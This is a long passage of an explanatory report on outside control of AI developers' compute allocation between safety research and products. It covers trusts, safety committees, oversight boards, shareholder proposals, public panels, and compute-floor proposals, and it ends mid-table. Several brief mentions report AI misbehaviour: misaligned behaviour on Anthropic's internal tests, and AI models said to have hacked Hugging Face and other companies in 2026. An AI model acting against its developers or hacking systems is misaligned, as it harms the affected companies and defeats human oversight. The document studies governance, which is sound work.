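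Less is known about what the trustees can see. In 2023 Anthropic said it had to notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can also block major decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Nothing published suggests that a quarterly compute budget counts as a major decision.

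NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Its four directors presumably could, since they are a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) finds that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought 6% of research compute was too little for safety could tell the board so, or ask candidates for director what share they would support. Removing a director over a few per cent of compute would be drastic, so in practice the trust can probably only advise on the split.

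The board's safety and risk committee is better placed to ask for figures. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. They could request the safety teams' budget and actual use every quarter without any change to the company's rules, but whether they do is not public.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, under a "failsafe" that Anthropic built in from the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older critique, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The share listing changed who holds the votes, and the seven co-founders now jointly hold their 50.1% of the general votes through a single Class F share. Other employees receive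 Class E shares, which have no economic value and vote only on limited matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders can't do it without the employees, Anthropic's staff have something close to a veto in a dispute between the founders and the trustees. That is an unusual formal power for employees of an AI developer, but it gives them no say over how the company divides its chips.

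The founders' extra votes can lapse. Under the final prospectus, as described in Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a 450-day period begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. When that period ends, the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust would then hold the most power in the company. thezvi expects it to be a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, the only alignment researcher among the first five trustees, left in 2024, and the current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Trustees without a technical background would have to rely on management to learn whether a safety team was short of chips.

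In October, Anthropic proposed putting 5% of its shares into a fund that could give to nonprofits or support its mission in other ways, Bilanz reported. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected at the time, the stake would be worth about $75 billion. The fund's purpose is broad enough to include paying for outside safety researchers' compute, but it would not change how Anthropic uses its own compute.

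### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. On 28 October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in OpenAI Group. It alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the Foundation's board chooses its own successors.

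The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to oppose it, on conditions. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, published the main ones:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
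- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation, with authority to review the company's safety practices in developing and releasing models.
- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has no seat on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get.
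- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These conditions give the committee more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have, but mainly over releases. The committee could refuse to approve a model until the company had run more tests, and the company would have to find chips for them. This power would have been less help to the Superalignment team, whose research concerned future systems with no release to delay.

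The rule that directors may not weigh profit when they consider safety issues could matter more for compute. The published conditions don't mention compute, so it is unclear whether the split between safety research and ChatGPT counts as a safety issue or as ordinary business. Executives have an obvious reason to call it ordinary business, since directors could then weigh profit. An attorney general could ask OpenAI which reading it follows.

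When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, as a Foundation director. That would meet the condition of two separate directors if he does not also sit on the company's board.

Outsiders can't tell how often the committee uses its power. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, citing confidentiality. The Foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. Its grants could pay for outside safety research, but they are separate from OpenAI's compute budget.

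Investors can't abolish the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, at least before the listing, according to Fortune (2026). The weak point at OpenAI is its agreement with the attorneys general. A critic Fortune interviewed would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify it because the structure made a share sale difficult. OpenAI has since postponed its sale to 2027. Anthropic's experience would make such a request harder to justify. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November with a trust choosing most of the directors, and that they closed the next day at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price.

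### What happened to earlier outside panels

In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers for its health unit, which worked with British hospitals. The former member of parliament Julian Huppert chaired the panel. The unit was already controversial because a London hospital trust had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned of kidney injury. The reviewers could question staff and see documents, had a small budget to commission their own work, and published an annual report that DeepMind could not edit. They hired a security firm to test DeepMind's systems, and in their 2018 report they pressed the company to explain its business model and its relationship with Google.

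DeepMind could ignore this advice, but it mostly engaged with it. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the team behind the app. The panel's design no longer suited a unit inside Google, so the reorganisation ended it without anyone having to dismiss the reviewers for their criticism.

Google's own council was far weaker. On 26 March 2019 the company named eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on matters such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met. The episode is therefore better evidence of the staff's influence than of the council's.

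Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for it in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The company chose the first co-chairs, then picked other members with them. Users can appeal the removal of a post to the board, and Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts. Meta doesn't have to follow the board's broader recommendations, but it must reply to them, normally within 60 days.

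A case from Cambodia showed the difference between the two powers. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta had to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took the video down but declined to suspend the accounts.

By the Oversight Board's count, Meta had carried out or started on about three quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations by 2025. That is a good record, but many of them required few resources, such as translating rules or telling users why a post had been removed. The board had no say when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, and it later criticised the company for acting hastily. The board has also had trouble getting information from Meta. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully open about a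 system that gave prominent users' posts extra review.

Meta's Oversight Board came closest to addressing the company's budget in 2022, when it advised Meta to invest in larger review teams so that staff would be available in the right time zones. Meta was free to refuse the recommendation.

The table compares these panels with the two bodies at AI developers.

| Body | Who chooses members | What it can see | What it can decide | Money of its own |
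|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health reviewers, 2016–2018 | DeepMind | Staff and documents | What to publish | Small budget from DeepMind |
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, since it never met | Nothing | None known |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Meta at first, with the co-chairs | Case files and answers from Meta | Whether single posts stay up | Irrevocable trust |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees, consulting Anthropic | Notice of some major actions | Who fills most board seats | Not disclosed |
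| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | What the company's directors see, through its chair | Whether a model may be released | The Foundation has its own |

Meta's Oversight Board has survived longest of the three panels, probably in large part because it has a separate fund. Meta can't take the money back, so closing the board would save it little. That protected the board from being abolished abruptly, as Google's council was. But the fund runs down unless Meta refills it, so it doesn't make the board permanently independent, and the board cut staff in 2024.

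DeepMind's reviewers had good access and could publish, so they were able to produce useful criticism, but they could not keep their panel going. The right to speak publicly can also influence a company after it rejects a panel's advice. In 2022 most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, voted against a trial of armed drones for the police. Axon announced a drone project for schools anyway, and nine members resigned publicly. The company paused the project within days. The resignations worked because the members had reputations of their own and were free to explain why they left.

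Binding power is harder to judge. Meta accepted it over individual posts, which are easy to restore or remove. OpenAI's nonprofit board had far greater power, but a staff revolt in November 2023 reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman. Companies seem to grant binding power when complying is easy, and people seem to resist it when complying is hard. Four or five cases are too few to be sure, particularly since the companies chose which powers to give.

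An outside panel on compute might therefore do better with a fund than with a vote. The $130 million that Meta first put into its Oversight Board's trust would pay for more than 7,000 experiments at $18,000 each, the cost of Anthropic's weak-supervision project. If a developer had to sell the panel compute at a fixed price, the panel could run some of the safety research that managers had turned down. Like the Oversight Board, it would need access to the company's people and models to choose well, and the right to publish what it found.

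### The standards body the companies are planning

On 24 September 2026 The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were setting up a safety organisation without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, relied on people familiar with the plan, so the details may change.

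SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by American brokers and writes and enforces rules for them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar body for AI in July. The SEC supervises FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note, but SAFA, as reported, would have no such supervisor. The companies had first wanted a federal role, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 adds that the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an order for one. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

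李 gives the fullest account of who might run SAFA. Candidates for its top posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and investor David Friedberg. Christiano and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, were the candidates for scientific adviser. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list, though ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that they had contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar.

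These people are outsiders in that none works for the three companies, but none represents staff, users or the wider public. They also come from a small pool. Christiano, for example, ran alignment research at OpenAI, then served as an Anthropic trustee, and now reportedly sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Barnes would have a conflict of interest, because SAFA would set the qualifications for auditors and METR already assesses the same companies.

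The planned work includes support for outside tests before release, rules for reporting safety incidents, and a system for accrediting auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA would become a barrier to smaller competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier body that the three companies founded with Microsoft, told The Information that companies sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

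The Frontier Model Forum is a reason for caution about relying on outsiders in particular. In *Our purpose*, the companies behind it said they would set up an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds to guide its priorities. Three years later, they were designing another organisation to do much of the work.

None of SAFA's reported functions covers compute allocation, but one could. SAFA would set out how developers must carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. OpenAI's 20% pledge is one of these, and a common rule for counting safety compute would have prevented much of the argument about it. Anthropic has said that there is no standard method for counting safety compute, so it might welcome one. But the companies would pay for SAFA and help write the rule, and each would have a reason to count generously.

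### What shareholders can ask for

Buying shares is the one way almost anyone can get a formal hearing at a listed company. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a shareholder can put a proposal of up to 500 words on the ballot after holding at least $25,000 of stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Most proposals are requests, which the board may refuse even if a majority votes in favour.

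A company can leave a shareholder proposal off its ballot if the proposal deals with ordinary business. The SEC's longstanding reasons are that managers have to be able to run the company day to day and that shareholders as a group are badly placed to settle complicated details. Both reasons apply closely to compute allocation. But a proposal may stay on the ballot if it raises a policy issue significant enough to go beyond daily business. In early 2024 the SEC's staff used this exception to keep AI proposals on the ballots of Apple and Disney.

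The exception has since become narrower and less certain. In February 2025 SEC staff went back to asking whether an issue is significant to the particular company, not just to society. That November they stopped ruling on most disputes for the coming season, so companies could exclude proposals on their own judgement, at the risk of a lawsuit. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had also suggested that companies incorporated in Delaware might be able to exclude non-binding proposals altogether.

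Shareholders have voted on several AI proposals, though none of those in the table asked about compute.

| Company and meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | about 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | about 37% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI | about 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | about 17% |
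| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | about 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains AI training data | about 36% |

The low figures at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are due in large part to shares with extra votes. Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 51% of Alphabet's. If the founders voted against the proposals and all other shareholders voted, the 17% support at Meta was about 44% of the non-founder votes, and the 18% at Alphabet was about 37%. That would make outside shareholders at both companies roughly as sympathetic as those at Apple. The founders could have defeated either proposal even if every other shareholder had supported it.

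Anthropic's founders have the same advantage. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which was for sale. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of general votes no matter how much new stock the company sells. General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't agree, those votes generally follow the ordinary shareholders' votes, so an outside proposal could pass without the founders' support only if they were split.

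Extra votes also protect executives from investors who want less safety work. Several of Anthropic's suppliers own its shares and earn more when it buys more compute. According to Zinner, Google invested about $10 billion at the listing and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has no general vote. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to cut its safety budget would face the same 50.1% as those who wanted to raise it.

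A shareholder who bought $25,000 of Anthropic stock on the first day, about 300 shares at the offer price, can submit a proposal from November 2027. A request that the company give at least 8% of its research compute to safety would probably fail as ordinary business, because it dictates an exact figure to managers. A request to publish the percentage every year would stand a better chance, because it leaves the decision with managers and safety is plainly significant to a company whose charter is about developing AI responsibly.

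Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, including the standards it uses to measure progress and facts based on them. Safety research's share of compute would fit well in this statement, and Anthropic already knows how to calculate it. Shareholders who together own at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation may also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Some Anthropic researchers probably own that much individually. A suit over a few per cent of compute would be unlikely to succeed, though, because courts defer to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision.

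## Public and patient panels that set research priorities

Most people who use AI models own no shares in the companies that make them, so they can't file even a non-binding shareholder proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have asked members of the public for advice, but their published exercises covered how models should behave and what products should do, not compute, budgets or research priorities. Outside AI, British patients have helped choose medical research questions for about twenty years, and some cities let residents decide how to spend part of the public budget.

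### OpenAI's grants and survey

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten $100,000 grants to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its results by 20 October, about fourteen weeks after the planned selection date.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) limited the programme it announced to questions about model behaviour, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice. OpenAI chose this limit because it could change a model to follow the public's answer and compare it with the unchanged version. Nobody can test a compute budget that way, because a company can't run a second copy of itself with its compute divided differently. The results were not binding, and OpenAI listed the risk of "participation washing", which means involving people to make a decision look more democratic than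 it is.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied for the grants and ten won. Many of the winners found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, which would matter for a panel on safety spending recruited the same way. One team drafted guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccines. But every session included a few people who objected to any limit on what a chatbot may answer, and the majority outvoted them.

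OpenAI then set up a team to feed public opinion into its models. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes a first attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible.

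Participants had no vote on the proposals, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the proposals matched what they had meant. The company acknowledges both this and that participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. An exercise about compute would fail with that second limitation, because giving more compute to one use leaves less for others.

### Anthropic's public constitution

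Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to find out what the public would put in one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

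A program sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 650 members, of whom 95% agree with a statement, and group B has 350, of whom 40% agree. About 76% of all voters agree, but the score is the product of the two groups' rates, 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The cut-off for the public constitution was about 0.72, so this statement would fail. The rule protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also blocks anything that one sizeable group dislikes.

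Voters can also agree with as many statements as they like, so the same person can support more safety research, faster answers and lower prices without choosing among them. Inclusive.AI, one of the teams that received an OpenAI grant, tried a method better suited to budgets, in which participants spread voting tokens across many statements.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and performed equally well on language and mathematics tasks. Human raters noticed little difference between the two models.

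Anthropic made one change to its commercial models as a result. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) reports that the company added a principle telling Claude to be understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. The public constitution contained 95 ideas, so if half were new, Anthropic adopted about one in fifty of the new ones. It gave no reasons for leaving out the others.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) points out that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment. Abiri concludes that the company's research arm showed that democratic input works and its product arm ignored the evidence. "Ignored" is a little strong, given the disability principle. But when a company asks a thousand people for advice and doesn't explain any of its refusals, they can't tell whether it considered what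 they wrote.

The organisers also decided what counted as relevant. They removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not make the model do that. This was reasonable for their purpose, but they would probably also have removed a statement asking Anthropic to spend more on safety research.

In 2026 outsiders influenced an experiment at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions the company had begun holding with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the way a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour was markedly rarer on several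 internal tests, though the researchers don't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

Of these exercises, this one came closest to setting research priorities. Anthropic chose the guests, picked the idea and decided to test it, so the scholars had influence but no right to it.

### Meta's community forums

Meta began its forums in 2022 and runs them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab and polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country, and participants get help with internet access and childcare if they need it. They study briefing materials, discuss the issues in groups of 8 to 10 on a platform moderated by software, and question experts. They answer survey questions before and after the forum so the organisers can see how opinions change as people learn more.

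| Forum | Participants | Changes that Meta credits to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying in virtual worlds, 2022 | about 6,000 in 32 countries | A tool that detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds |
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | User notifications, rules on chatbots' memory, a more neutral default style |
| AI agents, October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | None named |
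| AI agents, with other companies, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | None named |

The changes in the second row come from Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*. It is hard to tell how many of them the company would have made anyway. Participants overwhelmingly agreed, for example, that a chatbot should use people's past conversations as long as those people know about it, which also suits a company that sells personalised products.

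Meta has promised to publish updates on how each of its forums affects its decisions. In March 2026, 17 months after the 2024 forum, it updated *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. The update lists what participants favoured but no decision that followed. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, about a forum that Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere joined, also lists participants' preferences but no resulting decision.

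In November 2025, another forum dealt more directly with who should have power over the technology. Meta asked 550 people in India and the United States who should set the rules for AI glasses and similar devices. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results in June, including participants' views on who should decide about the use of AI glasses in different places.

Meta picks subjects that matter to society, involve hard trade-offs and affect more than one product. The division of compute between safety research and new products meets all three conditions, but Meta would have to put it on the agenda.

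### How the James Lind Alliance works

The James Lind Alliance is a British nonprofit, founded in 2004, that helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the most important unanswered questions about a disease. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, now pays for it. Its founders were responding to evidence that researchers studied the wrong things. In 2000, for example, Tallon and colleagues found that the vast majority of published studies of treatments for knee arthritis were drug trials, while patients and the people who treated them had little interest in more of these and wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (2015) opens with this example and describes such comparisons as rare.

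Anyone connected with a disease can start a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership. *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* describes the steps. A steering group first surveys people on what they want to know about the disease. The organisers then search the literature and drop questions that research has already answered. A second survey ranks the rest. Finally, a workshop of patients, carers and clinicians agrees on a top ten from the questions with the most support. In *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership in congenital heart disease*, Drury, Brown and colleagues (2025) discuss their own partnership and call the method the gold standard.

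Researchers who don't treat patients can help, but they don't vote, and neither do employees of drug companies. A partnership usually takes 12 to 18 months. By 2026 the alliance had supported more than 200 partnerships.

The method works without technical training because patients in a partnership are asked only to judge, from what they already know, whether answering a research question would make any difference to living with the disease. Scientists who review applications for supercomputer time have to judge whether a project can succeed, which does take technical training.

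### Whether research followed the lists

Nobody is required to act on a top ten list. The NIHR invites researchers to apply for money to study questions from the lists, but their proposals have to be good enough to win it.

Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, noted that few studies had followed the priority lists after publication. They interviewed 20 people who together knew 25 partnerships, and 13 of the 20 had led one. Interviews like these can help explain why one priority gets funding and another doesn't, but they can't show how often each happens, particularly when most interviewees had led a partnership.

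Research on vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their colour, is a successful example. In 2011 a partnership published its list of research priorities, which included the question of whether light therapy works better when combined with creams. The NIHR paid for a trial with 517 patients. About nine years after the list was published, in 2020, Thomas, Batchelor and colleagues reported that 27% of patients who used both treatments considered them successful, compared with 17% of those who used only a steroid cream. Thomas and Batchelor had also helped to run the partnership, which probably helped.

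A priority list made without patients or families supports the same conclusion. In 2015 a network of children's emergency doctors and researchers in Britain and Ireland collected 60 questions from its own members and ranked them. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that large studies have since addressed most of the priorities and influenced national guidelines. The network set the priorities and then ran the studies, so it had no one else to persuade. However, the doctors may have favoured questions they already wanted to study.

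Both cases suggest that a list is more likely to lead to research if the people who can do the research help make it. An AI developer that wanted to use a public list would therefore need some of its own safety researchers to attend the panel's meetings, even if they didn't vote.

### Residents who divide a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend part of a city's money. Porto Alegre in Brazil began doing this in 1989. Residents met by neighbourhood to rank what they needed, such as sewers or paved streets, and elected delegates who drew up an investment plan with city officials. The city reported each year on what it had built.

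Gonçalves (2014), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil*, compared Brazilian cities that adopted participatory budgeting between 1990 and 2004 with those that didn't. The adopters shifted spending towards sanitation and health, as residents had asked, and their infant mortality fell by roughly one to two more deaths per 1,000 births than in the other cities. The cities weren't chosen at random, and mayors who adopted participatory budgeting may have already cared more about sanitation. Even so, the study is fairly good evidence that people without technical training can move public money to where it does more good.

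Participatory budgeting, as practiced in Porto Alegre, only partly carries over to AI. The city's residents knew better than any official which streets flooded, but nobody outside an AI developer has comparable knowledge of its research, and few people could say what another 1% of compute would do for safety. The city's elected politicians also wanted residents' votes, whereas an AI company's executives don't depend on the public in that way.

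### Advice without power

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the classic criticism of consultation. Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, described a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. It resembles the four degrees of participation used for compute, but Arnstein classed both informing and consulting people as tokenism, because neither assures them that officials will act on what they say. By that standard, all the developers' exercises were token participation.

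Sloane, Moss and colleagues apply the argument to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn that companies can use people's contributions as cheap or unpaid work and present this as inclusion. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, also worry that companies will co-opt participation, but discuss a case in which the participants kept control. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of people speaking Māori and refused to hand them over to technology companies. It could refuse because it owned something the companies wanted, whereas members of a survey panel own nothing comparable.

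In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) regard Meta's forums and Anthropic's experiment as promising first steps towards processes with real influence. Abiri doubts that a company's own process, however thoughtful, can ever confer democratic authority, and wants public institutions to hold that authority instead.

Consultation can also do harm by making a decision look legitimate. When a panel agrees with a policy the company already has, the company can cite the agreement as public support, even though the policy would have been the same without the panel. OpenAI's finding that people agreed with its rules about 80% of the time is useful, but it doesn't show that the public influenced those rules.

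The best evidence on what happens to public proposals comes from local government. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spain. Officials were much less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive, challenged existing policy or lacked support inside the administration. Anthropic's disability principle cost little and challenged no existing policy. Moving a few per cent of compute from products to safety research would be expensive and contradict a decision executives had already made, so a purely advisory panel that requested it would probably not get it.

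The same study found that participatory budgeting and better-run processes led to more action. This supports the usual reply to Arnstein, that consultation is worth having if the question is narrow and the organisation has to answer. A developer can easily agree with a public panel that tells it to "take safety seriously" and then forget the advice. Ten specific questions are harder to ignore if the company has promised to say within 60 days how much compute it will give each one, or why it will give none. Meta already has to reply to its Oversight Board's recommendations within about 60 days.

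A partnership on medical chatbots could follow the James Lind Alliance closely. Patients, nurses and the contract workers who rate medical answers would send in their questions, such as whether a chatbot gives in when a patient insists on stopping a medicine. Safety researchers would turn these into experiments and drop any that somebody had already run. Ten experiments that each cost as little as Anthropic's weak-supervision project would use $180,000 of compute in total, so the cost of compute would not be a good reason for a developer to refuse.

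Speed would be a bigger problem, since a partnership can take 18 months and developers may release several new models in that time. The organisers could shorten the process by running the surveys online, and they could update the list every few months.

The method is also weakest on the dangers that worry many AI researchers most. Patients can say what research they need because they live with the disease, but few people have experienced an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. The nearest equivalent to patients may be the engineers at Hugging Face and the other companies that AI models hacked in 2026.

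## Minimum compute shares set from outside

A public panel can recommend more safety research, but a developer's executives still decide how much compute that research gets. Some researchers and advocacy groups propose limiting this discretion with a compute floor, a minimum share of compute that a company must give to a specified use. Most want the government to set it. Employees and outsiders would propose the figure, check whether companies met it and, in one version, use some of the chips themselves.

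### The 70/25 plan

The most detailed proposal appeared in August 2026, a week after the Pacing the Frontier petition. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four ways for the government to slow the leading American companies:

- order a temporary pause, by making companies use all their compute to serve customers;
- set compute floors;
- let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
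- cap the risk each company may run, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors making the estimate.

The group thinks a risk cap would be best if the government could run it well, but that a cap needs the most preparation. The group wrote the plan in about a week and calls it tentative.

In its example of compute floors, a company gives at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes. About 5% remains for capabilities research, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with them. At Anthropic, these floors would at least quadruple safety research's share and leave capabilities research with about a tenth of what it had in the first half of 2026.

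The group gives 70% and 25% as examples and doesn't calculate either. The US government would choose the real figures and adjust them as tests showed how fast models were improving. The group thinks state governments or an agreement among the companies might also work. Staff, users and the public would have no vote on the figures.

To keep companies from using customer traffic for research, the group would ban them from training on customers' conversations and from buying back training data that an outside firm generated with their models.

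### Publishing instead of classifying

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to be bad at judging which work counts as safety research, because companies know far more about their own projects. Auditors would therefore mainly check that the company had published the work.

Suppose an experiment uses $10 million of compute and finds a way to make models more capable. The finding is worth $30 million to a company that keeps it secret, but $4 million if every competitor can read it. The company gains $20 million if it keeps the finding secret, but loses $6 million if it runs the experiment on compute that comes with a duty to publish.

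A company has less incentive to favor capabilities work over safety work once a floor is in force, because it then has to spend the compute on published work anyway. Executives might prefer a capabilities project worth $4 million to a safety project with no commercial value to them, but they would have to choose it in public, where auditors and rival researchers could point it out.

Publishing everything would also make some safety research less useful. Companies would keep their newest code and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, so researchers would not be testing the systems that worry them. As a compromise, the group proposes publishing all results by default, and all code except for agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full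 records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was made public.

The floor would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities. The government would raise it to about 25% once the rules seemed to produce more safety progress than capabilities progress. The group wants the government and companies to start a pilot now, with a floor between 5% and 20%. Anthropic may already be close to the bottom of that range, so a 5% floor would mainly change what it had to publish. A 20% floor would require it to devote at least three times as much compute to safety.

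Companies could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This part of the plan would give outsiders the most influence, because the nonprofits would choose the experiments. At Anthropic's rate of spending, 5% is about $2 billion a year, and the nonprofits would have far too few researchers to use that much compute.

### A third of the budget, or a trigger

The call for a fixed share predates the pacing debate. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, which Science published in May 2024, has 25 authors, including several of the best-known researchers in the field. It cites estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

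They asked for a share of budgets, which a company could meet by hiring people without reassigning any chips. The work they count is broader than most safety teams' remit, since it includes reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They didn't say who would check compliance. The table applies their one-third share to Anthropic's compute, treating everything except service to paying customers as R&D.

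| Division of compute | Customers | Safety research | Capabilities research and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
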